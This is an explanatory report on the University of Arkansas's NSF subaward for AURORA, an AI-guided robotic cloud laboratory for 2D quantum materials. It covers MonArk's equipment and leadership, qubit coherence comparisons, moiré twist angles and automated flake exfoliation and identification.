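# The University of Arkansas's $3.4 million NSF award for robot-run, AI-guided quantum materials research (AURORA)

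## What did the University of Arkansas receive, and for what?

On 13 October 2026 the University of Arkansas announced in *Robots and AI Could Speed Search for Quantum Materials* (2026) that its Arkansas Materials Institute will receive $3.4 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to speed up the search for materials that could improve quantum devices. Quantum devices are computers, sensors and communication links that exploit the behaviour of matter at the scale of atoms. The university already has a robotic laboratory for such materials in Fayetteville, the MonArk NSF Quantum Foundry. It will use the award to add artificial intelligence and remote access, so that researchers can run experiments without travelling to a laboratory.

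The $3.4 million is Arkansas's share of AURORA (Autonomous Utah Resource for Open Research Automation), a four-year, $20 million project led by the University of Utah. Arkansas receives the money as a subaward, meaning that Utah passes on part of its grant. In July 2026, the NSF chose AURORA as one of 20 "programmable cloud laboratories", whose instruments outside users can program and run over the internet.

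Two professors lead the work at Arkansas. Hugh Churchill, a physicist, directs the Arkansas Materials Institute and is AURORA's lead for industry and characterization, which means measuring what a material or device does. Khoa Luu, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science, leads the AI team and expects procedures that once took months to take hours or minutes. Both men have worked with MonArk since it began in 2021.

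The institute is newer than the laboratory. Churchill said in KUAF's radio interview, *New Arkansas Materials Institute puts UofA research at atomic scale*, that it is a merger of the university's Institute for Nanoscale Science and Engineering and a graduate program in materials science. The university still called the institute new in August 2026, in *Material Gains* (2026).

### Flakes, stacks and qubits

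A quantum material is one whose useful behaviour depends on quantum effects, such as superconductivity (the flow of electric current without resistance) or strong interactions between electrons. The boundary is loose because quantum mechanics governs all matter, but an engineer can mostly ignore quantum mechanics when working with copper wire, and can't when working with a superconductor.

MonArk works with 2D materials, which are crystals one or a few atoms thick. In the KUAF interview, Churchill compared the bulk crystals they come from to a ream of paper, in which each sheet is fairly strong but easy to lift off the pile. The bonds within a layer are strong and the bonds between layers are weak, so a researcher can peel off a single layer. Churchill said thousands of crystals have this structure. The most familiar 2D material is graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. The field took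 off in 2004, when physicists used Scotch tape to peel off graphene, according to *Qumus* (2026), a paper about an AI system that makes 2D materials by itself.

The peeling leaves small pieces, called flakes, on a chip. They are typically some micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across. A stack is several flakes layered in an order and orientation that the researcher has chosen; most papers call it a "heterostructure". *Quantum 2D Materials*, from Luu's group, the CVIU Lab, describes stacking as a way to build entirely new systems with tailored functions. In practice the work is slow. Churchill told KUAF that 2D materials have few applications today because they are difficult to manufacture, and that difficulty is the main argument for using robots.

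The Arkansas announcement gives more attention to the quantum computer than to any other quantum device. Its basic unit is the qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition of 0 and 1 until someone measures it. The university compares a qubit to a spinning coin. That is a fair first picture, but a spinning coin has a definite position at every instant, even if nobody can follow it, whereas on the standard account a qubit in superposition has no hidden value of 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical object, and its material affects how well it works. "To have a good qubit, you have to come up with the right material," Luu said.

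The aim includes more than computers. When MonArk began, Nicholas Borys, a physicist who helped found it, told the Montana broadcaster KXLF that quantum mechanics also offers very secure communication and sensitive measurements.

A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments in a closed loop, with software using each result to choose the next experiment. This separates AURORA from an ordinary automated laboratory, where a robot might peel crystals on command but a person still decides what to peel. According to the University of Utah's *U Selected for Elite National Network of AI-driven 'Cloud Laboratories'* (2026), AURORA will fabricate quantum devices, measure them at very low temperatures and feed the measurements to AI models that choose what to build next.

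### How much money it is

The subaward is 17% of AURORA's $20 million, or about $850,000 a year if spread evenly over four years. The university's announcement does not include a budget, so it is unclear how the money is divided among instruments, software and salaries.

The payments may also come in yearly instalments. Rice University in Houston leads one of the other 19 laboratories. According to NSF's *PCL-Test Bed* award record, its grant runs from 1 August 2026 to 31 July 2030, with an estimated total of $19.9 million. The NSF committed just under $5 million, a quarter of the total, when it made the award on 21 July 2026. Utah's grant likely has the same terms, since it is nearly the same size and comes from the same program. If so, the NSF has committed about a quarter of AURORA's money so far, and most of the Arkansas share depends on later instalments.

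Either way, $850,000 a year is enough to extend a laboratory, but it would pay for only a small part of founding one, as MonArk's cost shows.

### MonArk, the laboratory behind the award

The robots have been in development for five years, although the Arkansas announcement says the money is to "create" a robot-controlled research infrastructure. The MonArk foundry, named for Montana and Arkansas, dates from 17 August 2021, when the US government published *NSF announces award for MonArk Quantum Foundry* (2021). That award gave Montana State University and the University of Arkansas $20 million over six years to operate the foundry jointly. Their collaborators were in eleven other states, most of which win little federal research money. MonArk was the second such foundry the NSF had funded, after one at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

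About $10.6 million of the $20 million grant was for Arkansas, according to the University of Arkansas's *MonArk NSF Quantum Foundry Established With $20 Million Grant*. Yves Idzerda, a dean at Montana State, became director, with Churchill of Arkansas and Borys of Montana State as associate directors. Luu joined as co-leader of the machine learning work. Each campus was to have a production line, with robots taking over the tedious work of stacking 2D materials.

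Much of what AURORA promises was already in that plan. The 2021 federal notice described an automated "loop" of peeling, growing, measuring and assembling materials. The two universities also wanted many outside researchers to benefit, either by requesting devices, which the foundry's staff would make, or by using the foundry's instruments on their own samples. AURORA will change this access by letting outside researchers operate the machines over the internet, with an AI model to help choose the experiment.

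In February 2022 the NSF added $2.2 million to the foundry's funding to bring in two more institutions, the University of Arkansas at Pine Bluff and South Dakota's School of Mines and Technology, according to *NSF Partners with White House on Quantum Workforce* (2022). That is consistent with the $22.2 million total in a July 2023 copy of the award record on HigherGov, a site that tracks government grants.

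The same record lists 31 August 2027 as the older award's end date. Arkansas's $10.6 million from that award over six years averages nearly $1.8 million a year, about twice what the AURORA subaward will bring. The two grants will overlap for roughly AURORA's first year. After that, unless the NSF extends or renews the older award, the Fayetteville laboratory will have more users to serve and less NSF money from these two grants than it had before AURORA.

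The equipment already in Fayetteville covers most of the steps from crystal to measurement. A directory entry for outside users, *MonArk NSF Quantum Foundry*, lists an automated peeling machine and a roll-to-roll system for handling the tape, and mentions vouchers that may cover visitors' costs. The peeling machine is called 2D-QMaP, after the title of the 2021 award ("2D-quantum materials pipeline"). For measurement, the foundry has a dilution refrigerator, which cools devices to within a small fraction of a degree of absolute zero, a magnetometer, and several instruments that study materials with light. Davari Dolatabadi, Goss and colleagues presented this equipment at a physics meeting in March 2025, in *2D Materials-based Quantum Device Fabrication Processes at the MonArk NSF Quantum Foundry*. Their examples of finished work included graphene devices through which electrons move unusually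 freely, and semiconductor-superconductor hybrids that can be tuned with a voltage.

Some researchers connected to the foundry also work with AI. Luu's group trains neural networks to recognize flakes in microscope images, and Churchill and Borys both appear in the author biographies of *QuPAINT* (2026), a paper on using AI models to characterize quantum materials.

### Where MonArk is now

Where MonArk is based was easier to state when it was simply split between two campuses, before Borys moved. An older profile on a University of Utah site describes him as a co-leader of the team that set up MonArk at Montana State, where he ran its day-to-day operations. He is now an associate professor of physics at Utah, and in July 2026 Utah described MonArk as a foundry of its own College of Science, "based in the Borys Lab". The same announcement calls the Arkansas laboratory "a companion MonArk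 facility".

Montana State University describes MonArk on its website as a joint program of Montana State and Arkansas, with a Montana State division. Utah's announcement does not mention Montana State.

MonArk has working sites in Fayetteville and Salt Lake City, and Montana State says it also has a division in Bozeman. It is unclear whether the Bozeman machines went to Utah with Borys or Utah acquired its own. This matters less for the Arkansas award because AURORA's plan involves only the first two sites. Researchers will build and debug new instruments and software in Fayetteville, then use the working versions in Salt Lake City.

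### Who runs AURORA

AURORA combines MonArk with CloudLab, another project that the NSF had already funded. CloudLab is a computing platform at the University of Utah's Kahlert School of Computing that gives researchers remote access to machines, and more than 20,000 researchers have used it. MonArk supplies the robots, and CloudLab brings long experience of letting outside users operate expensive equipment remotely. According to the university's materials science department, the combined system will handle peeling, stacking, device fabrication, low-temperature electrical measurement and the archiving of results.

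In July Utah named six leaders, five of them its own professors. Churchill is the exception. Arkansas's announcement in October added Luu.

| Part of the project | Who leads it | University |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project (director) | Taylor Sparks, materials science and engineering | Utah |
| Science | Vikram Deshpande, physics | Utah |
| Automation | Nicholas Borys, physics | Utah |
| Data | Rob Ricci, computing | Utah |
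| Industry and characterization | Hugh Churchill, physics | Arkansas |
| AI, according to Utah | Mike Kirby, computing | Utah |
| AI team, according to Arkansas | Khoa Luu, electrical engineering and computer science | Arkansas |

The last two rows differ slightly on who leads AURORA's AI work. Utah calls Kirby "the AI lead" and does not mention Luu, while Arkansas writes that Luu "leads AURORA's AI team" and does not mention Kirby. Both statements could be true if, for instance, Kirby is responsible for AI across the whole project and Luu heads the group that builds the models. Universities also often describe shared projects from the point of view of their own staff. Neither university's announcement explains how the two roles relate, so it is unclear who decides what AURORA's AI will do.

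Both universities name Johns Hopkins University and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in California, as further collaborators. Utah also lists four industry partners: the Southwest Advanced Prototyping Hub, Atomic Sandwiches, nOhm Devices and NTS Innovations. Montana State, which held the original award for the MonArk foundry, is on neither university's list for AURORA, the foundry's largest extension. The lists may be incomplete, since both universities introduce them with the word "include".

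## Why look for quantum materials among atom-thin crystals?

Khoa Luu says in the University of Arkansas announcement that a good qubit needs the right material. A qubit's quality depends largely on how long it keeps its energy and how long a superposition survives in it, and defects and stray charges in the surrounding solid shorten both times. 2D materials appeal to researchers because their surfaces can be very clean and almost any of them can be stacked on any other. The best published qubits built from them still fall well short of the best conventional ones, so the case for searching among them rests mostly on the number of combinations nobody has tried.

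### What makes a good qubit

The relaxation time, T1, measures how long a qubit holds its energy. Park, Zaman and colleagues (2026), in *An All-van-der-Waals Qubit*, measured it in the usual way on a superconducting circuit at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They put the qubit in state 1 with a microwave pulse, waited, and then read it out. Over many repetitions with different waits, the share of 1s falls exponentially, and T1 is the time it takes to drop to about 37% of its starting value. T1 averaged 55 microseconds (millionths of a second).

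The coherence time, T2, measures how long a superposition lasts. Besides its proportions of 0 and 1, a superposition has a phase, which determines how the two parts combine in later operations. If the qubit's frequency wanders, the phase becomes unpredictable, even if the qubit loses no energy. To measure T2, the MIT group created an equal superposition with one pulse, waited, and used a second pulse to convert the phase into a readable 0 or 1. T2 averaged 1.9 microseconds. They then added a pulse halfway through the wait to reverse the phase built up so far, so that the effects of slow drifts in the two halves cancelled. This technique, called an echo, raised T2 to 21 microseconds. The T2 figures for 2D devices below were all measured with an echo.

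A formula connects the two times:

1/T2 = 1/(2 × T1) + 1/Tφ

Tφ is the time over which the qubit's phase would scramble if the qubit never lost energy. Even without frequency noise, energy loss limits T2 to twice T1. The MIT qubit's T1 of 55 microseconds and T2 of 21 microseconds give a Tφ of about 26 microseconds, so noise in the qubit's frequency shortens T2 more than energy loss does.

Several features of a solid shorten these times. Most superconducting qubits contain aluminium oxide that lacks a regular crystal structure, and some of its atoms can flip between two arrangements, absorbing the qubit's energy. Charges that hop in and out of traps near a qubit shift its frequency. In qubits that use the spin of an electron, charged defects, the magnetism of atomic nuclei and vibrations of the crystal do the most to shorten these times, according to Guido Burkard of the University of Konstanz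 in his chapter of the *Valleytronics in 2D Materials Roadmap* (2026).

A designer therefore wants few defects, little electrical noise and clean interfaces between materials. The exact requirements depend on the device. For example, a missing atom can add noise to a qubit in one device but serve as the qubit in another.

### Why layers help

Growing one ordinary crystal on another without defects usually requires nearly the same spacing between atoms in both, which rules out most pairs. Weak attractions called van der Waals forces hold the layers of a 2D stack together, and they don't require the atoms in neighboring layers to line up and bond. Researchers can therefore combine superconductors, semiconductors and insulators with sharp boundaries, even if their atomic spacings differ, according to *Roadmap* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2D materials for quantum technology.

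A peeled layer also has almost no unfinished chemical bonds on its flat faces, whereas a cut through silicon leaves such bonds, which can trap charge. The most useful crystal for protecting and separating other layers is hexagonal boron nitride (hBN), a flat insulator. *Advances and opportunities for automated robotic preparation of 2D materials* (Davari, Duong and colleagues, 2026), a review by the MonArk team, describes how graphene devices improved each time researchers gave the electrons a cleaner environment, first by laying the graphene on hBN, then by sealing it between two hBN layers, and then by replacing metal control electrodes with graphite.

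Liebregts and Wang (2026) caution in *Two-Dimensional Materials toward CMOS-Compatible Scalable Quantum Hardware* that a clean crystal surface doesn't guarantee a clean interface in the finished device. The polymer stamps that pick up flakes leave residue, and bubbles and wrinkles form between layers.

Researchers can also change how a 2D material behaves after making the device. A voltage on a nearby electrode, or gate, adds or removes electrons throughout a layer only an atom or so thick. A gate can't do this throughout a thick piece of metal. In one superconducting qubit with a graphene junction, a gate shifted the frequency over a range of 6 gigahertz, but the qubit's T1 was only about 36 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), according to Yan and colleagues.

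### Superconducting circuits

The MIT device is a transmon, a widely used type of superconducting qubit. A transmon combines a capacitor with a Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by a barrier thin enough for pairs of electrons to tunnel through. Designers of conventional transmons spread the capacitor across the chip to limit how much of the electric field passes through surfaces that dissipate energy. Each qubit therefore occupies an area roughly 300 micrometres square, which is a problem for devices that need a great many qubits.

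With hBN, the capacitor can instead be two small superconducting plates with a thin crystal between them. This works because hBN turns very little of the energy in an oscillating electric field into heat. Its loss tangent, the standard measure of this loss, is below 0.00001 at low temperature, according to Park and colleagues, more than a hundred times lower than that of typical deposited oxides. Yan and colleagues report that transmons with hBN capacitors and ordinary aluminium junctions have reached relaxation and coherence times of up to 25 microseconds while taking up 250 times less area.

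Two groups have since replaced the junction as well. In *Coherent and compact van der Waals transmon qubits*, Balgley, Park and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University put a layer of tungsten diselenide, a semiconductor, between two flakes of niobium diselenide, a superconductor. One small stack served as both junction and capacitor. T1 ranged from 0.27 to 1.67 microseconds in the three devices for which they gave averages, and separate tests suggested that energy loss inside the stack limited it. Nine months later the MIT group reported its 55 microseconds, using two or three layers of hBN as the barrier instead of the semiconductor.

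Part of that 33-fold improvement on the best Columbia average comes from the choice of frequency. For the same quality of material, a lower-frequency qubit keeps its energy for longer, and the MIT qubit runs at 2.0 gigahertz, compared with 5.8 for the Columbia one. The MIT qubit lasts about 110,000 cycles and the Columbia qubit about 9,700, so the gain is nearer elevenfold, which is still large for one year. The main figures come from a single device, though, and the MIT group saw what look like residues on its surface. The group also attributes the short 1.9-microsecond figure to a circuit design that is sensitive to stray charge. A larger junction should reduce that sensitivity.

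Grown films may also provide the benefits of hBN flakes. In *TLS loss in superconducting resonators on epitaxial hBN thin films*, Christiansen-Salameh, Temples and colleagues (2026) grew a few layers of hBN directly on sapphire and built niobium resonators on top. The loss tangent was around one in a million, and the resonators performed nearly as well as a control set without hBN. If grown films prove as good as flakes in working qubits, a manufacturer could coat whole wafers instead of peeling flakes. Flakes would then be most useful earlier, for finding which combinations are worth learning to grow.

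### Electrons trapped in graphene

A quantum dot is a tiny region that holds one or a few electrons, and the spin of a trapped electron can serve as a qubit. Carbon is a promising host because about 99% of its atoms have nuclei with no spin, so its nuclei cause little magnetic disturbance. But single-layer graphene is a poor trap because it has no band gap, the range of forbidden energies that lets engineers confine electrons with voltages. Applying an electric field across bilayer graphene opens a gap, and gate electrodes can then shape the trap.

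An electron in graphene also has a property called its valley, which specifies which of two separate low-energy states of motion it occupies. *Long-lived valley states in bilayer graphene quantum dots* (2023) reported valley relaxation times above half a second. *Spin-Valley Protected Kramers Pair in Bilayer Graphene* (2024) reported a relaxation time of 38 seconds for a pair of states that differ in both spin and valley. To relax from one to the other, the electron (or, in this experiment, the hole left by a missing electron) must change both at once, and the known disturbances change only one. When only the spin had to flip, the relaxation time was 0.4 seconds.

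Thirty-eight seconds is a very long relaxation time. It limits the coherence time, T2, to at most 76 seconds, but T2 could still be as short as a microsecond. In December 2025 Yan and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured spin or valley coherence in these dots, and in September 2026 Liebregts and Wang still listed coherent control of the spin as the next step. Bilayer graphene therefore has one of the two properties a qubit needs, a long relaxation time, but whether it has the other, a long coherence time, is unknown. Experimenters have measured coherence for a different kind of state, which stores information in which of two dots an electron occupies, and it lasted less than a billionth of a second.

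Electrical noise gives some indirect evidence. *Low-Frequency Charge Noise in Bilayer Graphene Quantum Dots* (Richter, Ruckriegel and colleagues, 2026) reports fluctuations in the current through a dot tuned so that a tiny shift in its energy causes a large change in the current. The median noise was 1.16 microelectronvolts per root hertz at 1 hertz, within the typical range of 0.1 to 10 for established materials such as silicon and germanium.

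The ETH Zurich team reads this as support for bilayer graphene. The result is reassuring because people assemble these stacks in ordinary air, while the rival crystals grow in ultra-high vacuum. But it also shows that flat, clean layers haven't yet made graphene dots less noisy than dots in those crystals. Richter and colleagues suggest this may be because the noise comes from the oxide layers and metal gates that nearly all such devices share. If so, a better crystal won't help much until those parts improve.

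### Light sources and sensors

2D materials also have uses outside computing, such as single-photon emitters. These release one particle of light at a time, which is useful for sending encryption keys that an eavesdropper can't copy unnoticed. In tungsten diselenide, small strained spots trap electrons and emit single photons, usually at very low temperatures. Defects in hBN emit them at room temperature. Researchers have already used both materials in first demonstrations of quantum key distribution, according to Yan and colleagues. But the colour of the light drifts and differs from one emitter to the next, and many quantum technologies need identical photons.

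Defects in hBN can also act as sensors. Where a boron atom is missing, the electrons left behind have a spin that a laser can set and read at room temperature, and this spin responds to magnetic fields, temperature and strain. The best-known sensor of this kind is a defect in diamond, but a thin hBN flake can bring its defects closer to a sample than a thick diamond can, to within tenths of a nanometre. Researchers have used such flakes to image magnetic patterns in other 2D materials.

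These defects are less impressive as qubits. Their coherence at room temperature typically lasts tens to hundreds of nanoseconds, much less than in diamond. Liebregts and Wang cite one hand-picked hBN spin with a T1 of about 16 microseconds and a T2 of about 2.5 microseconds. Although hBN is a good insulator for superconducting circuits, all the common isotopes of boron and nitrogen have nuclear spins, which create magnetic noise that disturbs electron spins. Researchers can reduce this noise by choosing certain isotopes, but Yan and colleagues don't expect that to eliminate it.

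### The conventional competition

None of the leading types of quantum computer depends on stacked flakes. Superconducting processors use deposited metal films, silicon spin qubits are made in the same kind of factory as ordinary chips, and trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines hold individual atoms in a vacuum.

| Qubit | Relaxation time (T1) | Coherence time (T2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading conventional transmons | over 1 millisecond | over 1 millisecond |
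| MIT transmon made of 2D materials | 55 microseconds | 21 microseconds |
| Best Columbia transmon made of 2D materials | 1.67 microseconds | 3.29 microseconds |
| Selected hBN spin at room temperature | 16 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds |
| Spin-valley states in bilayer graphene | 38 seconds | not yet measured |

The conventional figures come from *2D transmons with lifetimes and coherence times exceeding 1 millisecond* (2025). The "2D" in that title refers to a circuit that lies flat on a chip, not to 2D materials. These transmons keep their energy at least 18 times longer than the MIT qubit and their coherence nearly 50 times longer.

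The gap in manufacturing is even wider. Liebregts and Wang report that 393 of 400 superconducting qubits worked in a test of devices made on the 300-millimetre wafers used by the chip industry. In a silicon device from a similar production line, researchers controlled all eight qubits and measured a T2 of up to 1.31 milliseconds, though they entangled only one neighbouring pair. The comparison includes no wafer-wide yields or figures for the accuracy of operations for 2D qubits, and the 2D results come from one or a few devices each.

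One can reasonably conclude that 2D materials will not displace these platforms. The chapter on superconducting qubits in Yan and colleagues' survey acknowledges that 2D qubits have moderate lifetimes and immature manufacturing, but argues that their strengths are small size and a wide choice of materials. It predicts that they will complement conventional qubits rather than replace them, with 2D stacks used to test ideas that conventional circuits could later adopt.

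Some evidence suggests this could work. In an earlier Columbia device, simple electrical measurements on similar junctions predicted the finished qubit's frequency to within about 10%. If that holds more widely, a laboratory could screen many candidate stacks with these simple measurements and build full qubits only from the best. Such screening seems a more realistic aim for a project like AURORA than building a quantum computer from 2D materials.

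Liebregts and Wang's criticism is also an argument for automation. A group with only one or two devices can't tell whether a good result comes from the design, the flake or luck. Dozens of devices built to the same recipe would show which, but few students have the patience to stack that many by hand.

### A twist of one degree

Twist is a setting that ordinary crystals don't have. If a researcher lays one sheet of graphene on another at a slight angle, the two honeycombs of atoms drift in and out of alignment and produce a larger repeating pattern, as two overlapping window screens do. Physicists call it a moiré pattern. Its period λ, the distance from one repeat to the next, depends on the twist angle θ and on the spacing a of the original lattice:

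λ = a / (2 sin(θ/2))

For graphene, a is 0.246 nanometres. At a twist of 1.1°, half the angle is 0.55° and its sine is 0.0096, so the period is 0.246 divided by twice that sine (0.0192), or 12.8 nanometres. This is 52 times the lattice spacing. Each repeat of the pattern contains about 11,000 atoms, and a smaller twist makes the period longer.

Electrons in a single sheet of graphene move very fast. In a twisted pair they also hop between the sheets, and at a twist of about 1.1°, which physicists call the magic angle, the hopping almost cancels their forward motion. An electron's energy then barely depends on its momentum, a condition known as a flat band. In most metals, electrons have so much kinetic energy that their mutual repulsion is secondary. In a flat band, repulsion dominates, and the same pair of sheets can become an insulator or a superconductor as the gate voltage changes.

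The cancellation occurs only near particular twist angles, because the energy of the electrons' motion across the moiré pattern grows with the angle while the strength of the hopping stays about the same. *An AI-driven robotic system for two-dimensional hetero-assemblies* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the tolerance as about 0.2° either way. The pattern's period is 15.7 nanometres at 0.9° and 10.8 nanometres at 1.3°. The area of each repeat, which determines how many electrons it takes to fill the flat band, is 49% larger at 0.9° than at 1.1°, and 28% smaller at 1.3°.

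Rotating a flake 20 micrometres wide by 0.2° moves its far edge by about 70 nanometres, less than an ordinary optical microscope can resolve. Li and colleagues checked one of their stacks by scanning it with a fine probe and found a period of about 12 nanometres. According to the formula, that corresponds to a twist of 1.17°, well within the tolerance.

A wrong twist angle is also hard to correct because, unlike a gate voltage, which researchers can change at any time, the angle in a normal device is fixed once the layers are together. Flakes sometimes slip or stretch during assembly, so the angle can vary even within one device. The *Valleytronics in 2D Materials Roadmap* describes control of the moiré period as not yet reliable, and Li and colleagues mention flat-band studies in which fewer than one sample in 20 was usable.

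So far the benefits have mostly been in physics research. Researchers use moiré stacks to imitate systems of strongly interacting electrons that are too complicated to calculate. They have also made Josephson junctions within a single twisted crystal, using gates to make neighbouring regions superconducting or normal. Liebregts and Wang class those junctions as working components, but nobody has yet operated one as a qubit.

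### A billion three-layer stacks

The MonArk review calls the number of ways to combine layered materials "limitless". Suppose a laboratory has just 1,000 of the thousands of layered crystals and builds three-layer stacks, in which the order matters and the same crystal may appear more than once. With 1,000 choices for each layer, there are 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or a billion, possible stacks. Each stack also has two twist angles, and only ten settings for each would raise the total to 100 billion. Varying the thickness of a layer or the voltage on a gate would raise it further.

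Most of these stacks would surely be uninteresting, and many of the crystals would degrade in air. Even so, experiments have covered only a tiny part of the range. The *Qumus* paper reports that after two decades they still concentrate on graphene, its relatives and a few compounds like tungsten diselenide, and it attributes this mainly to slow manual work.

Supply is another reason. A robot in Fayetteville can peel only crystals that someone has grown, and Liebregts and Wang note that relatively few laboratories grow high-quality ones. For example, Kenji Watanabe and Takashi Taniguchi, of Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, grew the hBN for the MIT qubit and also co-authored the Columbia, ETH Zurich, *Qumus* and twisted-graphene papers.

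This caution is also partly sensible. When a device made of familiar crystals fails, a researcher can suspect the assembly, but with an unfamiliar crystal the fault could lie anywhere. A graduate student who has spent weeks on one stack has good reason to avoid that risk.

Robots make it easier to test each stack, but they can't test every possible one. Li and colleagues' machine built 100 stacks in about 200 hours. At that rate, it would need nearly 230,000 years to build a billion, so most of the time savings have to come from using software to select which stacks to skip.

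## How do robots peel off atom-thin flakes and find the usable ones?

A person or machine has to peel the flakes for every stack and then find the few worth using. Machines can now peel graphene about as productively as an experienced person. Finding the right flakes is harder, because one layer of atoms barely changes the colour of a chip and such thin flakes are rare. Khoa Luu's group assembled 280,526 labelled flakes for *QuPAINT*, its paper on AI models for quantum materials, and fewer than 1% of them are single-layer flakes, or monolayers.

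### Tape, a crystal and a chip

*Automated Tabletop Exfoliation and Identification of Monolayer Graphene Flakes* (Courtney, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the hand method used by physicists at Stanford University. A graphite crystal has roughly 10,000 to a million layers. The researcher presses a small crystal between two pieces of sticky tape and pulls them apart, which splits the crystal and leaves part of it on each piece. Each repeat roughly doubles the area that graphite covers, so eight repeats spread a crystal of 9 square millimetres over about 23 square centimetres. The researcher then presses the tape onto a silicon chip with a thin oxide layer on top, heats both to about 90°C, lets them cool and pulls the tape off, leaving some of the graphite on the chip as flakes.

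The thickness of those flakes is mostly luck. The Stanford team illustrates this with a simple model in which every split divides a piece in the same uneven proportion. If the proportion is 30 to 70, a piece that starts with N layers and lands on the thinner side in k out of n splits ends up with this many layers:

N × 0.3^k × 0.7^(n − k)

Splitting 100,000 layers eight times leaves pieces that range from about 7 layers to about 5,800. Pulling the tape off the chip splits them again, and most monolayers come from the underside of a thicker piece.

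The Stanford team assumes that heating mainly helps the glue flow around the flakes and grip them better, because it doesn't loosen the crystal itself. The energy holding graphite's layers together is about 40 to 60 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and even at 127°C the heat energy per atom is only about 25 thousandths. Pressing harder or waiting longer should also help the glue grip.

Other methods produce larger flakes or more of them, but have drawbacks for delicate quantum devices. Gold sticks to many 2D crystals so firmly that a gold film can lift off a single layer as wide as the original crystal. Researchers usually have to etch the gold away afterward, which may leave metal behind. In their review for MonArk, Davari and colleagues cite a study in which a gold film became useless for peeling after six minutes in air. Breaking crystals apart in a liquid yields large quantities,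 but the flakes are typically less than a micrometre across and may carry solvent residue.

### What a machine changes

The Stanford team's machine, the eXfoliator, is a motorized arm above a hot plate and measures about half a metre in each direction. It works on a silicon wafer 76 millimetres across and covers 25 square centimetres at a time, at least five times the area of a typical chip. A run has four steps:

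1. A person coats one tape with graphite by hand, uses it to coat a second tape, and mounts the second tape on a flat plate.
2. The arm presses the plate onto the wafer at about 30 kilopascals, at least three times as hard as people usually press.
3. The hot plate holds the wafer at a set temperature between 25 and 105°C, and the wafer then cools to near room temperature.
4. The arm pulls the tape away at a set speed, from a millionth of a metre to a centimetre per second, and at an angle of 60 to 80 degrees.

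The designers meant the machine to do the coating in step 1 as well, but people turned out to be more efficient at it.

The team made 33 wafers with different combinations of speed and temperature. They counted a monolayer as useful if it was larger than 200 square micrometres and clear of thicker graphite. Of the 1,027 monolayers above that size, 353 qualified, or about 11 per wafer. A typical run produced three or more monolayers of at least 400 square micrometres, the size researchers prefer for twisted graphene.

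Speed and temperature mattered less than the team had expected. Slower peeling gave more monolayers for the same amount of graphite, 2.8 per square millimetre at the slowest speed against 1.1 at the fastest. But runs at the same speed also differed widely, even though the machine controls the pull very precisely. The team suspects the cause was the tape, along with humidity and dirt on the wafer. A person still coats the tape by hand, and that may be the step that matters most. The slowest speed takes more than 13 hours per wafer, and heat leaves more glue behind, so for future runs the team preferred 100 micrometres per second, which takes 8 minutes, without heating.

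The machine isn't dramatically faster than a person. It takes about 83 minutes, with 15 for preparation, 8 for the preferred recipe, and 60 for scanning and searching. According to a survey of the Stanford group, its members would need between 55 minutes and four and a half hours to peel and search the same area by hand. The main gains are that the operator can do something else for much of the time and that beginners don't need months of practice. David Goldhaber-Gordon, one of the machine's designers, told the American Institute of Physics that it keeps up with the laboratory's most experienced members and beats most beginners.

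Few other groups have published work on automatic peeling, according to Davari and colleagues. Kobayashi and coworkers built a peeling device from off-the-shelf parts, which produced its largest monolayers at its slowest speed, about 2 micrometres per second. A reel-to-reel coater makes continuous films quickly but doesn't control their thickness. The QPress at Brookhaven National Laboratory peels, catalogues and stacks flakes, but people have to move samples between its instruments.

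The Stanford data show only a weak trend, so Davari and colleagues are generous in taking them, together with the Kobayashi results, as a sign that controlling the speed improves both yield and consistency. Their review is more persuasive in its criticism that none of these machines uses measurements of its flakes to adjust the next pull.

### MonArk's exfoliator

The peeling machine in Fayetteville is part of a line of robots that peel crystals, identify single layers and stack them. Borys called this line 2D-QMaP in a talk at a physics meeting, *2D Quantum Materials Pipelines for automated production of 2D heterostructures*, and reported that the robots make these steps significantly faster and more repeatable. Neither his abstract nor the directory entry *MonArk NSF Quantum Foundry* gives the number of flakes per run, the peeling speed or the success rate. Davari and colleagues, most of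 whom work at MonArk, also leave the foundry's own peeling machine out of their table comparing machines, so it is unknown whether it outperforms the Stanford machine.

Public details of MonArk's roll-to-roll tape system are just as scarce. *Roll-to-Roll Mechanized Exfoliator and Automatic 2D Materials Transfer and Layering System* (2024), a patent application for a machine of this general type, describes adhesive tape that runs between two reversible reels, a roller that presses the tape down, and a stage that holds the source material. Turning the reels back and forth could replace repeated folding by hand. Brookhaven National Laboratory also uses rollers in its exfoliator and can set the rolling and peeling conditions independently. If MonArk's system coats every tape the same way, it would handle the step that the Stanford team had to leave to people.

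MonArk has an advantage with crystals that degrade in air. Its robots peel, catalogue and stack flakes inside linked gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets filled with an unreactive gas, according to Davari Dolatabadi and colleagues. The eXfoliator works in open air, but it is small enough to fit in a glovebox.

### Why one layer of atoms is visible

A graphene monolayer is about a third of a nanometre thick and lets through 97.7% of visible light, so it would be almost impossible to see on a window. It does show up under an ordinary microscope when it sits on silicon coated with the right thickness of oxide.

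The reason is thin-film interference, the effect that colours soap bubbles. Some light reflects from the top of the oxide and some from the silicon underneath, which is a longer path. With 90 nanometres of oxide and a refractive index of 1.46, the extra path is 2 × 90 × 1.46, or about 263 nanometres. This is nearly half a wavelength of green light, so the two reflections partly cancel and the chip looks dark in green. A flake on top absorbs a little light and changes how much the reflections cancel. Because the bare chip reflects so little, even a small change is noticeable.

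The contrast C expresses that change as a share of the original reflection:

C = (R₀ − R) / R₀

R₀ is the fraction of light the bare chip reflects, and R is the fraction the chip and flake reflect together. Software calculates both by adding up the waves from all the boundaries between materials, using two rules that *QuPAINT* also uses. At a boundary between materials with refractive indices n₁ and n₂, the reflected wave has (n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂) times the height of the incoming one. A layer of thickness d and refractive index n delays a wave of wavelength λ that crosses it by a phase of 2πnd/λ.

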